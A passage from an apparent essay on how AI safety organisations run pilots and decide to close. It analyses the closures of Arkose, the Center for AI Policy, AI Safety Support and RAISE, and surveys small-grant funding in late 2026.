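Even if a pilot shows that a tool works and that researchers want it, an AI company may release an equivalent a few months later. The project is then worth only those months of earlier access. In the example from the first section, success was worth $4 million and scaling cost $1 million. If success is worth only $0.4 million because someone else would soon have done the same, even a perfect pilot is a waste of money. Founders therefore need to ask who else is likely to build the tool, and when, before testing whether they can build it themselves.

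### Measuring a lower risk of catastrophe

Mehta refused to estimate how much his platform would reduce the risk of a catastrophe because he thought such numbers were meaningless. He now thinks he probably should have made them up anyway, since the argument alone did not persuade funders.

His skepticism was reasonable. Suppose a project lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. Nobody could detect that difference from whether the catastrophe happened, and if it did happen, the information would come too late to use. When MHI's founders doubted their proxy measure, they could look up three studies that had counted pregnancies. AI safety has no equivalent studies, so its pilots measure adoption (users, citations, participants) or output, such as papers and benchmark scores.

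*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) calls a project a "hidden failure" if it has users, citations and funding but achieves nothing or makes matters worse. Such a project may address a problem that has little to do with catastrophic risk, or offer a solution that doesn't work. The paper cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who puts the chance that his own work on AI does more good than harm at barely above 50%.

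Their proposed answer is a formula, which also appears in *Startup lessons for AI safety*, the post that urges founders to "ship fast, kill fast":

impact = adoption × effectiveness

Effectiveness here means impact per unit of adoption, so the formula is true by definition, but it helps in interpreting pilot results. A tool that nobody uses has no impact, which makes low adoption a good reason to stop. If effectiveness is negative, growth increases the harm, so attracting many users in a pilot is a reason to close. The post's example is research that helps safety a little but helps AI companies build more capable systems a lot.

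Coordinal had almost no adoption, and its effectiveness was uncertain. RE-Bench consists of general AI engineering tasks, so a high score was equally good evidence that the system could speed up work on more dangerous AI. Mehta's case for the platform depended on safety researchers benefiting more from it than everyone else, which he had not tested.

Estimates of effectiveness are better at ruling projects out than at confirming them. *Startup lessons for AI safety* suggests using a problem's share of the total risk as an upper limit, since completely solving a problem that accounts for 3% of the risk cannot remove more than 3%. That share is a guess, but it may be good enough to reject a project aimed at a minor problem. Brinkman and colleagues add that experts can often give specific reasons why an idea is unlikely to matter, but concede that experts disagree in some areas.

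Low adoption can also mislead, because basic research may go unused for years before it matters. A founder who builds a tool can defend a rule to close the project if it has too few users, but a founder who does theoretical research mostly can't. Neither can justify scaling up by adoption alone.

### Rethink Priorities' earlier attempt

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, tried to incubate projects on catastrophic risk in 2023 and moved away from the approach after eight months. Ben Snodin, who led the team, reported that the work took about 2.5 staff-years. The team listed around 300 ideas, seriously considered 19 and looked for founders for four. It expected to launch one, a project to prepare university students for careers in US policy, with about $65,000 to start. The team also ran an AI advocacy project itself. Snodin estimated that five similar staff would launch about two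 projects a year.

Rethink Priorities was looking for founders to take on ideas it had researched, while many of Catalyze's participants arrived with their own ideas, so its lower number is not directly comparable with Catalyze's eleven.

The team had aimed to launch one project by the end of October 2023 and expected to be about two months late. Snodin saw the delay as only mild evidence against the approach and gave more weight to assumptions that had turned out wrong. Money was scarcer than the team had expected, funders were skeptical of incubators, and strong founders were hard to find. AI safety projects also tended to lack a product or quick feedback, so experience with ordinary startups was less useful. His reasoning is closer to the review that led MHI to close than to a kill criterion.

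He advised people who want to start an incubator to found something else first, partly because funding for AI projects would probably improve within one or two years. The improvement seems to have taken longer. Mehta was still pessimistic about starting organizations in 2026 because of the funding available, although GovAI wrote that July that ambitious projects had more funding available than ever. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next large increase in funding to AI companies' stock market listings.

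Snodin also regretted how his team had chosen ideas. It had scored them on several weighted criteria, and he came to think it would have done better to learn what the most knowledgeable people in the field believed. At least once, the team found an area far more crowded than it had expected from its research. Mehta had used a similar rough scoring model when he applied to Catalyze, which led him to research automation, an area he judged severely neglected.

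Many of the ideas that Rethink Priorities considered needed only an existing organization willing to take them on, rather than a new one. Mehta similarly thought he might have done better running his own project with independent funding and a loose affiliation with an organization, which would have spared him much of the administration.

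## AI safety groups that closed when funding ran out

Mehta stopped work on Coordinal after a funder turned him down, before he had learned whether safety researchers wanted his platform. Four other AI safety groups also stopped when their money ran out between 2019 and 2025. None of them described a kill criterion, so the closures are weak evidence about whether the work was any good.

### Arkose and its 78%

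Arkose tried to draw experienced machine-learning researchers, such as professors, into AI safety. Its staff emailed 200 to 500 of them a week, and about 2.3% responded. Those who were interested got a call, which lasted 37 minutes on average. The charity spoke with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported in its closing post that 78% of them said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

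A footnote limits this claim to the 52% of participants who filled in the feedback form, or about 162 people. The 78% is therefore about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. The true share who benefited could be anywhere from 41%, if nobody who ignored the form did, to 89%, if they all did. People who found the call useless probably had less reason to fill in the form.

The timing of the survey is a bigger problem. Participants answered right after the call, before they could act on it, so the answers mostly measured intentions. Arkose also sent a form six months later, on which people reported taking concrete steps, but it had no comparison group to show what they would have done anyway. About 42% of the calls did not come from cold emails, and many of those people came through programs such as MATS and were already on their way into the field. Cold emails reached a more promising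 group, since Arkose judged that 46% of the people it found this way had known nothing about AI safety.

The charity could have run a fairly cheap test on that group by calling half of the 179 people straight away and the other half six months later, then comparing what the two halves did in the meantime. With about 90 people in each half, and if nearly all of them answered, the trial would probably detect a difference of around 20 percentage points.

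Cost was probably not the main obstacle. Arkose asked for $200,000. Together with its remaining money, that would have paid for 300 to 800 calls over a year, at roughly $250 to $670 in new money per call. If one call in 30 brought a professor into the field, each professor would have cost between $7,500 and $20,000, which a funder might well consider a bargain. But nobody could tell from the survey whether the rate was one in 30 or one in 300.

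It is unknown whether funders reasoned this way. In its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder interested in this kind of work and to several minor ones, but it got little feedback and often none. When a commenter asked why the survey results had not persuaded anyone, Arkose guessed that funders feared clumsy outreach might put senior researchers off AI safety. Several funders had earlier told Arkose that it was close to their bar for funding. A project just below that bar may still be good, because the funder may have only slightly better uses for the money. Arkose decided not to redesign its program to please funders, which was reasonable because it did not know what they wanted changed.

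### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on advanced AI. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and by January 2025 it had a team of ten. That May its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed to the public for donations. CAIP needed $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. Soon afterwards Jakub Kraus announced in CAIP's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77* (2025), that CAIP was closing for lack of funding, though new donations might still revive it.

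Green-Lowe's appeal listed 406 meetings with congressional offices, 46 press appearances and three cases in which an office accepted CAIP's edits to a draft bill. He would not name the offices, because that would break Washington norms. None of the three bills passed. Most of these figures measure activity rather than impact, and a CAIP researcher who later wrote a longer postmortem conceded that nobody really knows how much impact the group had.

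The researcher also admitted mistakes that neither the appeal nor the newsletter had mentioned. CAIP hired too quickly, which put people in roles that didn't suit them and left gaps in technical expertise. A restructuring only partly fixed this. Staff disagreed about the group's direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funders said these problems explained the refusals better than any hostility to advocacy did, and the researcher came to give CAIP's failings more weight.

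CAIP's fast hiring is understandable, because in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took 80 hours to recruit someone and one hour to raise the money for that person's salary. He denied that CAIP had planned badly, since its team was modest for the money then available. But a check written after half an hour is not evidence that a program works or a promise to renew, and CAIP used these checks to hire permanent staff. When its funding fell by more than half in 2025, Green-Lowe saw no way to shrink, because two lobbyists already had to cover all 535 members of Congress.

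His series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, argues that funders favor research over advocacy. He counted three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance, and four grantmakers with a research background for every one with advocacy experience. His colleague estimated that advocacy gets less than 3% of AI safety funding, a rough figure because many grants are private. These figures show where the money goes, but not whether the next dollar would do more good in advocacy. And one of the larger funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had backed CAIP more than once.

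Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had sent CAIP its reasons in an email that Green-Lowe published. The funder set an "especially high bar" for groups that lobby, partly because US tax law makes donations to them less attractive. It praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and did not find its lobbying record strong enough. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, wrote only that it knew of more promising work in AI policy than its donors could fund.

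Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish scoring criteria. If he had known in 2023 what results donors expected, he might have turned the job down, which he estimated could have saved them about $2 million. One grantmaker objected that groups would game such targets, for instance by scheduling hundreds of pointless meetings. When Green-Lowe called for more staff, a fund manager replied that very few qualified people want to evaluate grants full-time. One donor among the commenters gave $10,000 after thinking about it overnight. Another commenter complained that CAIP had been almost invisible on the forum where it was now asking for $1.6 million.

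The complaint about hidden criteria is stronger than the one about research. Incubators tell founders to choose a success metric, but a pilot that meets it can still end for lack of funding if the funder wanted something else. Founders should show the metric to a likely funder before the pilot starts and ask whether meeting it would be enough to get funded.

### Two earlier cases

AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, offered newcomers to the field coaching, a newsletter and help managing grants. In 2023 its head briefly announced an indefinite pause, citing lack of funding as one factor among others. A fuller explanation came only after a commenter asked for a postmortem: the head was burned out, and the project had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants for AI safety and related work.

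A few days after the announcement, the head learned that the LTFF had delayed because it was short of money. It would already have rejected an application below its usual bar. The delay had also made another donor hesitate weeks earlier. That donor could have paid for a whole year, but assumed that the LTFF had plenty of money and must have found something wrong. Lightspeed Grants, a funding program launched in 2023, used the term "donor-chicken" for donors waiting to see whether others will pay first. It warned that months of uncertainty are especially harmful to small experiments, because founders may have to wait once to start a test and again to act on a good result.

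RAISE aimed to build an online course in AI safety. According to *RAISE post-mortem* (2019), more than 80 people volunteered to write material, but most did not show up consistently. Donations then covered about one low salary, and the project never had more than two months of funding left, so its founder spent nearly all his time on overhead. The team then moved to the EA Hotel, which cheaply housed people working on such projects. It grew to about four people and soon had a minimum viable product.

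Two funders then refused to fund further work. The founder asked them which version of RAISE they would fund. They liked the goal but did not think the course was developing well. Another insider doubted that the course was needed, arguing that the field already had too much weak research and needed better researchers more than additional ones. The founder was tired, out of money and less convinced than before, so he quit.

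He drew lessons about building a network, savings and expertise before starting. In November 2021 he added a note about a newer Cambridge course that looked likely to succeed. He thought the main difference was that its organizers used existing readings, while RAISE had spent two years writing its own. Neither he nor anyone around him had thought of using existing readings, and the original postmortem does not mention the idea. A pilot built from published papers could have tested demand for a course within weeks.

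### What the four groups disclosed

| Group | Results | Spending | Mistakes | How the decision came about | What happened to staff and materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkose | Number of calls, survey answers; no individual cases, for privacy | Only the $200,000 it needed | None | Funders declined with little feedback | Reading lists and job lists stay online; director offers advice to successors |
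| CAIP | Detailed counts of activity; a few edits to bills | $1.6 million a year | Hasty hiring, disagreement over direction | Long account of the refusals, with funders' emails | Some staff sought new jobs before the closure; internal documents available to a successor |
| AI Safety Support | None | None | None | In replies to comments only | Charity still supports other projects; head started a new one, Ashgro |
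| RAISE | A minimum viable product; no data on learners | Staff numbers, no total | Reliance on volunteers, starting without money or contacts | Conversations with funders, fatigue | Course material online; founder joined a Dutch bank |

A funder considering a group like Arkose could learn from it how many researchers reply to cold emails, which is useful, but not what the staff would do differently. A new founder can learn the most from RAISE, although it published far fewer numbers than Arkose or CAIP. None of the four disclosed both its total spending and a measured change in the people it was trying to help, so nobody can work out what their results cost.

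### The case for publishing, and its limits

The main argument for publishing a postmortem is that others can avoid repeating an error. AIM changed how it recruits founders after reading the Center for Effective Aid Policy's postmortem, but such clear examples are rare. The Cambridge organizers did the opposite of what RAISE had done, but there is no sign that they got the idea from its postmortem. The materials a closed group leaves behind may be a more dependable benefit, since a successor to CAIP could start from its model legislation.

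Founders can also gain respect by being honest about a closure. One reader who had opposed some of RAISE's plans wrote that the postmortem made him excited to see what its founder would do next. The Maternal Health Initiative's founders, who closed with money left, also got a warm response. Such praise makes it easier for the next founder to be honest.

But these accounts come from one side of a dispute. Green-Lowe's appeal does not mention that hasty hiring had hurt the organization, as it had according to his colleague's postmortem. Funders could correct the record but seldom do so in public, partly because they lack time.

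Founders also have reason to hold back, because they may need the same funders again. The research organization that stopped funding RAISE asked not to be named, and its name is left out of the postmortem. Green-Lowe was unusually blunt, but he used labels instead of names for individual grantmakers and gave the five largest funders an advance copy to check for errors. He still hoped to return to the field if funding became available.

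Many groups never write about why they closed. The head of AI Safety Support posted a short notice rather than wait for a longer explanation that would probably never have appeared. Someone who is exhausted and has just lost a salary has more urgent things to do than write a public account. A funder could set aside a few thousand dollars of each grant to pay for the writeup.

Published accounts of closures also give a distorted picture, because some groups never write one. Suppose 40 groups close, 20 for lack of money and 20 because their programs didn't work. If half of the first kind write a postmortem but only a tenth of the second kind do, 10 of the 12 published accounts will cite lack of money, though it caused only half of the closures. Founders who feel they were treated unfairly may well be keener to write than founders whose programs didn't work, though nobody has measured this.

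A few voluntary postmortems can't show which mistakes cause groups to close. RAISE operated with only two months of funding in reserve and CAIP hired too fast, but groups that survived may have done both. Finding out would require records of every project in a cohort, including those still running. Incubators and funders have those records, so a short standard report on every grant would be more informative than another dozen voluntary postmortems.

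### Small grants in late 2026

The LTFF has since closed as well. In August 2026 EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced that the fund's managers were stepping back because many other funders now make similar grants, they had other work they thought more valuable, and the grants they liked most were often legally awkward. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. It no longer accepts applications. About $2.8 million of its remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

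The successor fund suits pilots well. It is always open to applications and usually gives between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. At the launch, EA Funds said it would tolerate failure and argued that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. It also promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, which would address part of Green-Lowe's complaint. But the fund started with only about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000, and EA Funds warned that replies would be slow in the first few months.

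Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund is also closing, after a final round in late 2026. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had relied on that fund and the LTFF, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can will not recommend the Transformative AI Fund before evaluating it in early 2027, so some donors may hold back until then.

More money is available elsewhere. Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several large donors share advice and applications, expected to give about $20 million in its first round and hopes to run another every three months. Individuals, charities and companies can all apply. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he advises, had more to give in 2026 but also much better projects to choose from. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by individual experts,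 which could suit very small tests. They total $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each. The chance of getting a grant can be low, however. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* lists 42 winners among 654 applications to a program that covers many fields besides AI.

A founder can therefore probably find money for a first pilot more easily than AI Safety Support could in 2023, but can't count on a quick decision about the second grant, so the first grant should cover the wait. Two people paid $5,000 a month each need $60,000 for a six-month pilot. If they then spend a month writing up the results and four months waiting for an answer, they need $110,000, which is within the new fund's usual range. Founders should also let funders share their applications, since the LTFF passed its open applications to Lightcone Commons only where applicants had agreed.

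The extra $50,000 also makes a kill criterion usable. Founders who finish a pilot with five months of pay left can close because the results were bad and return the rest. Without the extra funding, they will run out of money around when the results come in and may never find out whether the program deserved to continue.
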